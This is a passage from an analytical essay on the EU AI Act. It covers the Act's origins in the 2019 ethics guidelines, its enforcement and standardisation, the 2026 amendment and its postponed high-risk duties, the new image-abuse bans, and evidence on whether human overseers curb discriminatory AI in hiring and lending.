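Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, write that the Commission resisted new legislation in 2018, partly because the General Data Protection Regulation had only just taken effect and nobody wanted to present it as outdated. That November, the expert group stopped discussing legislation because it feared finishing the Guidelines late. In June 2019, however, the group recommended new legal safeguards, including mandatory adherence to the Guidelines in the public sector. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised legislation. It is hard to prove that anyone meant to delay the law. Some members may well have hoped that ethics guidelines would prevent legislation, but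 the seven requirements in the Guidelines went on to inspire the new legal duties.

### Why principles need enforcement

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles or values for AI, and many had converged on the principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that such principles work for doctors because medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. They inherit a long tradition of good practice, which the profession has revised after scandals. They can use tested methods for turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees. Negligent doctors can also lose their licence to practise.

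The retailer's data team works for the retailer and owes the applicants no special loyalty. No profession has defined a good ranking model, no accepted method turns "fairness" into a formula, and no board can stop a careless developer from working. Mittelstadt adds that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several reasonable meanings that lead to different designs, so people can agree on a word without noticing that they disagree about what to build.

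He also cites a meta-analysis of codes of conduct in other fields, which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation made it part of its culture and actively enforced it. This is strong evidence against relying on published principles. It is weaker evidence for a statute, because employers can enforce their own codes, though they have little reason to when a code reduces their profit.

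Legislation can provide the sanctions that Mittelstadt found missing and impose duties towards the people affected, but it can't create a professional tradition or a tested method. A developer legally required to be fair still has to decide what fairness means. Mittelstadt therefore also wanted licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent audits, and case studies of real products that a profession could learn from.

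Lawyers who specialise in fundamental rights had a further reason for wanting law. Smuha and Karen Yeung, a former member of the expert group, responded with five colleagues to the Commission's April 2021 proposal in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021). The paper explains that anyone who interferes with a fundamental right must show that the interference is necessary and proportionate for a narrowly defined purpose. A court can reject a company's justification for infringing a right, but the company can weigh an ethical principle against its other aims as it sees fit.

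They therefore demanded that the law assign responsibility for harm, be enforced effectively, and give the public information and a say. They welcomed the proposal because it was binding but thought it fell short on all three demands. It gave people harmed by AI no way to complain or seek redress, and it let providers decide which risks were acceptable.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act assigns most duties to providers and deployers. In the amended text, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The retailer that built its own ranking tool is both. If it had bought the tool, the supplier would be the provider.

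The duties depend on what the system is for. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring loan applicants and marking exams, are legal under strict conditions. Chatbots, deepfakes and a few other applications carry disclosure duties, whether or not they are also high-risk. Most other systems have no new duties. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules.

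Before using its ranking tool, the retailer would have to carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements. It would identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the tool, and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It would then write the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark, which shows that a product meets Union rules, and register the tool in a European database. Afterwards it would have to monitor the tool in use, and a substantial modification would require a new assessment.

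For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, no outsider has to check compliance. Only certain biometric systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies conformity. Smuha and Yeung call this arrangement "meta-regulation", in which the law sets the goals and firms design and run their own controls. The retailer still checks its own compliance, but it now has to keep records and show them to an inspector who asks.

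Some of the Commission's critics supported assessing AI before use. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist in the expert group, called it the best idea in the Commission's White Paper of February 2020. They objected to limiting it to high-risk uses, because applications move from one use to another and their risks change over time.

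National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the AI Act. They can demand documents and data, investigate suspected breaches, and order a provider to withdraw or recall a system. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 99, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

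### What became of the four values

The table shows where each value appears in the Act. The last column concerns only the AI Act, so data protection, consumer and equality law may still apply.

| Value | Article | Duty | Who has the duty | What the Act leaves voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | 10 | Check training data for bias and deal with it | Providers of high-risk systems | The same checks on other systems |
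| Non-manipulation | 5 | Refrain from certain harmful manipulation and exploitation | Providers and deployers of any system | Avoiding milder forms of steering |
| Human oversight | 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Providers of high-risk systems | Oversight features in other systems |
| Human oversight | 26 | Assign oversight to competent people | Deployers of high-risk systems | Supervision of other systems |
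| Transparency | 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | Providers of high-risk systems | Instructions for other systems |
| Transparency | 50 | Disclose chatbots, deepfakes and similar uses | Providers and deployers of those systems | Disclosure of most other uses |
| Transparency | 86 | Explain the system's role in a harmful decision on request | Deployers of most listed high-risk systems | Explanations of other decisions |

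The law mainly encourages the rest of the 2019 Guidelines rather than requiring it. Recital 27 refers to the seven requirements, and Recital 165 encourages providers of systems that are not high-risk to adopt the high-risk rules voluntarily, but recitals only explain a law and impose no duties. Article 95 requires the authorities to promote voluntary codes of conduct for the same purpose. These codes may cover consulting the people affected, which the retailer admitted it had not done, but the retailer still has no duty to consult them.

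Only some of Metzinger's red lines became bans in the Act. It prohibits social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of real-time facial recognition in public places. It requires disclosure when AI poses as a person, and it does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Legislators restored some of the absolute limits that the expert group had given up, which supports the view that binding law can set limits that a negotiated voluntary text did not.

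The final Act also addresses some of the criticism from Smuha and colleagues. Anyone may complain to an authority about a suspected breach, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Smuha and Yeung fear that these assessments will become box-ticking, because the Act provides for an automated tool to simplify them.

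### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

The retailer's data team might consider a shortlist of 12 men and 8 women acceptable. Some of the women who just missed it would disagree, but the Act leaves the decision to the provider. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the law confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They wrote about the 2021 proposal and AI in public services, but the final Act still requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable".

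Their argument starts from the Commission's claim that people will not take up AI unless they trust it. The proposal aimed to make high-risk systems trustworthy through conformity assessments, which a system could pass only if its remaining risks were acceptable. In effect, a system counted as trustworthy if its developer found its risks acceptable. Laux and colleagues object that acceptability is a value judgement, on which technical experts have no special authority. They also think institutions maintain trustworthiness over time through checks, communication and accountability, so nobody can settle it before a system goes on sale.

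The plan may also fail to build trust. Research on risk finds that trust in institutions correlates with acceptance of risk, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust comes first, people must trust the AI Act and its authorities before the CE mark can reassure them. Making something more trustworthy also does not always make people trust it more. When the United Kingdom began publishing detailed annual reports on animal experiments, public mistrust of scientists apparently grew.

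*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more favourable reading, in which certification and the CE mark serve as proxies for trustworthiness within a larger system of governance, with human regulators overseeing the certification. Relying on proxies makes sense because nobody can inspect every system they encounter. The duty to monitor systems after sale also partly provides the continuous checks that Laux and colleagues want. But these proxies are useful only if they are usually right, which depends on how carefully providers assess themselves.

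### When an updated system is still the same system

A certificate also must apply to a particular system, and AI systems change. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* describes a hypothetical hospital that uses an AI system, licensed to twelve institutions, to sort emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model on new data every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. The provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a new assessment.

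The Act implicitly sets a test for whether a system remains the same over time. The first assessment fixes the system's purpose and the standard it must meet, and a substantial modification ends the certificate's validity. The Act has no corresponding test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. If twelve hospitals each use a copy of a system, an authority that finds a fault in one copy may therefore struggle to say whether the finding applies to the other eleven.

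The paper proposes that two systems count as the same if they have the same function and the same set of trustworthiness requirements, and meet those requirements to the same degree. Under a strict reading, two identical copies would count as different systems as soon as one performed slightly worse on a different group of patients. That may be useful to an inspector, but it would make certification unworkable without some tolerance for small differences. The proposal also needs standardised reports of trustworthiness, and the four conflicting ALTAI assessments of one Norwegian recommender suggest that such reports will be hard to produce.

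### Product safety and fundamental rights

Many of these difficulties come from the kind of law the Commission chose. The AI Act is modelled on the EU's product-safety rules, which also cover toys, radio equipment and medical devices. Smuha and Yeung doubt that this approach works well even for product safety. They cite a two-year comparison in which toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify most toys themselves, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. Recalls also depend on how hard authorities look for faults, so self-certification may explain only part of the gap.

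Independent certification can fail too. About 40,000 women in France received breast implants that the company PIP had filled with industrial instead of medical-grade silicone. A reputable German notified body had certified the implants, but it only had to audit PIP's quality management, not inspect the implants. An auditor who reads the retailer's documentation without testing the ranking tool could miss a fault in the same way. An audit by the retailer's own staff would hardly help, because outsiders rarely see the results of internal audits and do not consider them independent (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*).

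Respect for rights is also harder to measure than product safety. An engineer can measure how much of a chemical leaks from a toy and compare it with a limit. But whether a ranking tool violates an applicant's right to equal treatment depends on the job, the reasons for the criteria and the alternatives, so courts decide such cases one at a time. Smuha and Yeung doubt that any general standard could capture this in numbers. They also doubt that the engineers who write technical standards, or the firms that apply them, know enough about rights. When the expert group piloted its assessment list, most respondents were mystified by the request to consider fundamental rights.

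This objection is a good reason not to treat a CE mark as proof that a system respects rights, but a weaker reason to reject the Act's duties. A court hearing a discrimination claim needs to know what data the retailer used and how the tool behaved, and the Act requires the retailer to record both.

The Commission also argues on its web page that existing law is insufficient because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result. This makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring. The Commission does not address the product-safety objection there, but it explains that the duties are concentrated on a few uses because most AI systems pose little or no risk. On this reasoning, the Act supplements equality and data protection law by making violations easier to detect. That is a good argument as long as authorities or claimants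 actually see the records. Smuha and Yeung point out that an authority will examine a system only if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. An applicant who never learns why she was rejected can hardly provide that reason.

### What authorities could enforce by December 2026

Eight of the nine bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission. The ninth, on apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems just before they were due to apply, so by December 2026 no authority could have fined a provider or deployer for breaching Articles 10, 13, 14 or 26. Any enforcement had to concern other parts of the Act, such as the bans.

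Smuha and Yeung had expected the first evidence of the Act's effectiveness at the end of 2026. For non-discrimination and human oversight, which depend almost entirely on the high-risk rules, that evidence will now come later. In the meantime, the rejected applicant has to rely on equality and data protection law, as she would have before the Act.

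## The case for lighter and later rules

A company can agree that rejected job applicants deserve protection and still object to how the AI Act protects them. Its managers might say that compliance costs too much, or that another law already covers their product. In early 2026 they could also say that the duties on high-risk systems would apply before anyone had explained how to fulfil them. The EU largely accepted the complaint about timing in July 2026, when it postponed those duties.

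### Costs, overlaps and timing

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness that Europe was falling behind in advanced technology, partly because heavy and inconsistent regulation made it hard for young companies to grow. The AI Act had entered into force only a month earlier and none of its duties applied yet, so he could warn about its burden but not measure it. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks official phrases about the 2026 amendment, such as "burden reduction", suggest that EU policymakers listened to him (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

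The cost of compliance for a single system is hard to establish. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's amendment, called the compliance burden "heavier than expected" and warned of a significant increase in implementation costs, but gave no figure for either. The retailer from the earlier example would have to pay for risk assessment, testing, documentation and monitoring. Much of that work is the same whether a tool ranks 300 applicants or 300,000, so the burden is greater for small firms.

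Manufacturers also complain that a company building AI into a machine could have to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. The legislators agreed that the two might overlap, but elsewhere in the same text they maintain that the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them, because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Both statements can be true, since a law can cover a new risk and still force a manufacturer through a second procedure. The retailer can't make the manufacturers' argument, because no product-safety law covers a tool that ranks job applicants.

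The strongest argument is about timing, because even someone who agrees with the Act's duties can accept it. The duties on hiring tools and other listed high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Marcelin (2026), in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission asked in May 2023 for technical standards to be delivered by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. Governments were also late to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. A retailer trying to comply would have had to guess what an inspector would accept, and a wrong guess could have led to a large fine.

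Supporters of the original date could reply that the retailer needs no standard to keep records, count the women on its shortlists or explain the tool to its recruiters. That reply is good for the simplest duties, but less convincing for those that require judging how much testing, accuracy or supervision is enough. A large company can pay lawyers to make that judgement, but a start-up may have to wait for a standard. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

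### How harmonised standards work

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first requests a standard from a recognised standards organisation. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies made up of national standards organisations, which had set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The committee's experts write a draft, the public can comment during an enquiry, and the members vote.

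The Commission then checks whether the standard reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Providers who follow the standard then gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume they comply with the legal requirements it covers. A provider may use another method but must show that it is good enough.

According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes*, the presumption of conformity can cover Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act for high-risk systems. Standards therefore matter a great deal for non-discrimination, transparency and human oversight, but much less for non-manipulation, which the Act protects mainly through bans.

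Half the retailer's applicants were women, but the tool's top 20 contained 12 men and 8 women. If sex had no bearing on the ranking, chance alone would produce a shortlist with 8 women or fewer about one time in four, so a single shortlist is weak evidence that the tool favours men. The retailer needs to know how many past rankings to test and how large a gap it must correct, but Article 10 does not specify either. If a standard did, most providers would probably follow it because that would be the safest course.

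Standards of this kind have a long record in product safety, but *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that nobody had used them to attest to compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards reflects their history in product safety, calling for repeatable tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements that concern the product rather than a company's competence or resources. A product test can show whether the ranking tool lets a recruiter overrule it, but not whether the recruiter has the time and confidence to do so, which depends on the employer.

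### One finished standard

By 21 October 2026, when Marcelin's briefing was last updated, only one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, was in place. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, meaning its internal procedures, responsibilities and checks. The retailer could use it to organise its work, but following it would not show that the ranking tool itself meets the requirements on bias or human oversight. The drafts on risk management, logging, human oversight and bias were still in development. They still had to pass any remaining stages of drafting, public enquiry and approval, and then the Commission's review.

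EN 18286 gives some idea of how long the later stages take. The draft entered its public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and the final vote closed on 11 June 2026. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). These stages took about eleven and a half months. A draft that entered its enquiry in early December 2026 and moved at the same pace would gain legal effect about two weeks before the new deadline of 2 December 2027, leaving providers almost no time to apply it.

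To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. They wanted the key standards to be available by the end of 2026, a target they will almost certainly miss. The measures also reduce the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

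### Value decisions in a private committee

The pressure for speed strengthens the older objection that these committees make political decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) explains that the EU's system was meant to keep political decisions within EU institutions and leave only "purely technical" ones to standards bodies. But how far a hiring tool may disadvantage women is partly a political question, and so is the meaning of risk. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, as a way to meet the Act's quality management rules, partly because the standard's concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's.

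Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting of standards and that the public could not see who the experts worked for or what they said in meetings. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, and to make consultants name their clients. It cited two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in 2016 and held in 2024 that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The group inferred that the drafting should be open too.

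The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that the 2024 ruling therefore does not extend to drafts or minutes. It also said it did not know the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, thought the legal question was still open. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify disclosing minutes and lists of participants.

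The Commission addressed industry dominance by citing a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants described themselves and "independents" could include consultants whose clients are unknown. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, which depends on who can afford to attend for years. The European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for standards work, which has to cover AI and every other field.

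Still, the committee includes more than industry representatives. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The Commission argues, reasonably, that engineers from industry must take part because they understand the systems and will have to use the standards. Seven Commission officials observe the work, and in February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found several problems. Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard after the Official Journal has cited it.

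The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the standards undergo meaningful substantive review before the Commission approves them. But she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more transparent.

Her decision clears the Commission of neglecting its duties, but a narrower objection to private rule-making remains. The Commission can reject a standard that conflicts with the Act, but says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of one that satisfies the law. Where the Act sets no rule, for instance on how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, the committee's choice could therefore stand.

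The Commission could instead write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended this for questions about safety and fundamental rights that the standards fail to address. A public institution would then make the contested decisions and answer for them. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

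### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to reduce administrative and compliance burdens on business, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied to the retailer.

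| Date | What applies from then | Effect of the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty on AI literacy | Bans kept, literacy duty softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models | No delay |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | No delay, apart from a short grace period for marking the output of some existing systems |
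| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Postponed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed by 12 months |

Enforcement also began on schedule. On 2 August 2026, the Commission and national authorities started enforcing the rules that already applied, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports. The retailer therefore has to tell applicants that its chatbot is a machine, but it has until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for the ranking tool.

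The amendment also changed what some duties require. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "take measures to support" AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was especially burdensome for small ones. The change makes it harder to fault the retailer for giving its recruiters only a one-hour demonstration. But once the high-risk rules apply, the retailer will still have to assign oversight of the ranking tool to competent people.

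Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. A deployer that must assess the effects on fundamental rights can reuse parts of its data protection assessment. The amendment also lets more organisations use sensitive data to look for bias, under strict conditions.

For machinery, the legislators accepted much of the argument about overlap. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machines, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that manufacturers can skip the corresponding parts of the Act.

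### Two new bans

The legislators made the Act stricter in one area. They were responding to the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and to AI-generated images of child abuse. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

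A provider breaks the ban by selling a system made for this purpose. It can also break it with a general image generator, if users can predictably and repeatedly get such material from it without major technical changes and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions. These might include filters, refusal training and ways to report abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the material. Someone who makes such images privately is not a deployer, so other laws would apply, including criminal law.

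The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons or images made with consent. The ban on child abuse material has exceptions for criminal investigations and for testing whether a system complies. Authorities will still have to decide how often a safeguard may fail before it counts as inadequate, so even an absolute ban requires judgements about acceptable risk.

### Criticism from both sides

Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only gained time. She is largely right about a big retailer that uses a ranking tool, because the retailer will have nearly the same duties in December 2027 as it would have had in August 2026. The changes are more substantial for machine makers and small companies, though nobody can yet tell how much money these businesses will save.

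Civil society groups object that the amendment postponed protection. In November 2026 they were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The legislators wrote that they did not intend to reduce the level of protection, but someone whom a hiring tool rejects in early 2027 will have less protection than under the original timetable. The legislators' reasons for the delay are also open to criticism. They cited late standards and the lack of common specifications and guidance, but the Commission could have written the specifications and guidance itself.

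For some systems the delay could last much longer than 16 months. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new rules apply can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A provider that launches a hiring tool in the autumn of 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new employers for years.

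## Whether a human overseer protects people

Once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, the retailer will need competent people to oversee its ranking tool. The legislators expect them to catch problems that testing and documentation missed. Critics think overseers often fail at this and then take the blame for a system they could hardly control.

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), lawyers at KU Leuven, set out the case for human oversight. People may notice a system's errors and biases and correct them. They can also answer for a decision, which a machine can't. And they can respond to circumstances the system has no information about, as when a teacher learns that a failing pupil has to look after siblings at home.

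Critics can point to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving test car killed in the United States in 2018. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber, the company testing the car. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, an operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology and its makers.

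The two sides disagree partly about whether it is good to have someone to hold responsible. It is an advantage if that person could have prevented the harm, and an injustice if not. A useful test, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is whether anyone can trace the system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. The car's operator bears some responsibility because she was supposed to watch the road the whole time, but nobody can take over a car in a fifth of a second.

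### What Article 14 requires

The Commission describes three forms of oversight, in which a human in the loop takes part in each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system, and a human in command decides whether to use it at all. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) also describe a human out of the loop, which suits systems such as collision detection because people react too slowly.

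Article 14 of the AI Act does not prescribe any of these arrangements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The measures are meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Corrêa and colleagues note that Article 14 does not mention human autonomy, the principle from which the 2019 Guidelines derived oversight. Oversight that reduces no risks therefore does not fulfil the article's purpose, even if the overseer feels in control.

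The system must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the retailer's recruiter.

| What the overseer can do | What this might mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | She knows that the tool ranks people with career breaks lower |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily | She knows that a ranked list tempts her to stop reading early |
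| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that the 20th and 21st applicants may be almost equally suitable |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can interview the 45th applicant |
| Interrupt the system or stop it safely | She can switch off the ranking without losing any applications |

A recruiter could have all five of these abilities and still accept every ranking. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override, not that one be present. Under Article 26, the retailer must also give its overseers training and enough authority, and suspend the tool if risks or malfunctions arise.

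Automation bias is a psychological concept that rarely appears in legislation. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act divides responsibility for it unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer decides how many applications a recruiter must process in an hour. Awareness alone may also have little effect. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the duty into more practical questions, such as whether the tool offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction, and whether more than one person reviews each case.

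The Act requires a check by a second person only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate, so the exception can cover cases in which a false match could lead to someone's arrest.

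### When a score is already a decision

Human involvement has a different role in data protection law. People have a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but only if a machine makes those decisions alone. A company might therefore put an employee at the end of an automated process and argue that the right no longer applies. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder to sustain in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023.

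SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that the decision had been the bank's. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that otherwise the agency would owe applicants no explanation because it had not refused the loan, and the bank could not explain a score that it had not calculated.

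Such a score is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, legislation with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Corrêa and colleagues cite the case as one where the Court linked human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions.

The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly". According to the referring court in the German case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. In other cases, someone would have to find out how often staff depart from the score. The retailer's 280 unread applications are easy to classify because no person has considered them, but the 20 that the recruiter reads are harder. A company could also try to stay outside the rule by having staff occasionally depart from the score, whether or not this improved any decision.

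### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight would stop a discriminatory AI from affecting hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The professionals in the study were free to ignore the AI's advice.

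In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 tokens, worth €4.30, which an imaginary project turned into 300. They then chose how many tokens to send back to the lender. On average, applicants solved 61 sums and returned 108 tokens.

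The researchers used these results to train four models, two for hiring and two for banking, to predict which applicants would score in the top 30%. The "fair" models considered age, education, monthly income and an "interview score" from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also considered gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The team first tried standard software for reducing bias but could not get satisfactory results for both traits at once, so it left gender and nationality out of the fair models. This lowered the share of correct predictions from 91.7% to 84.5% in banking and from 91.3% to 84.5% in hiring. The fair models were still fair only in a narrow sense, because income, for example, can act as a proxy for gender.

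That summer, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Everyone saw the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those with an AI also saw its grade for each trait and an overall grade. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, or how much that person had paid back.

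The researchers told the deciders which AI they had. They warned the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and assured the fair group that relying on theirs would prevent discrimination by gender or nationality.

Neither AI had much influence. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, deciders picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Since they didn't, the groups with an AI earned no more than the group without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice too readily.

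But the advice still affected some choices, and the generic AI had as much influence as the fair one. Without AI, people favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, while the generic AI led people to discriminate against Italians. Oversight failed to prevent discrimination even though the overseers had received a warning and ignored much of the advice.

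Deciders were also more likely to choose applicants from groups they preferred. Before choosing, 51% had said they preferred male applicants and 60% that they preferred Germans, though Germans and Italians each tended to favour their own nationality. The paper concludes that deciders overrode the fair AI to suit their preferences and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. Its statistics support a weaker claim, that personal preferences influenced choices about as much with either AI as with none.

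Interviews with 13 of the deciders help explain their behaviour. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They thought they could judge an applicant's softer qualities better than an AI could. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

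Real hiring differs from this experiment in many ways. Recruiters usually read a CV and meet the person, and few jobs consist of adding up numbers. Some participants objected to the traits shown and to the format of the advice. The researchers did not test the models on a separate group of people, so the models may be less accurate than they seem, and the deciders may have lost less by ignoring them. The most important difference is the warning, since employers are rarely told that a tool they buy discriminates. Without a warning, the deciders might have followed the generic AI more readily, so the experiment may understate the danger.

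### When people follow a biased machine

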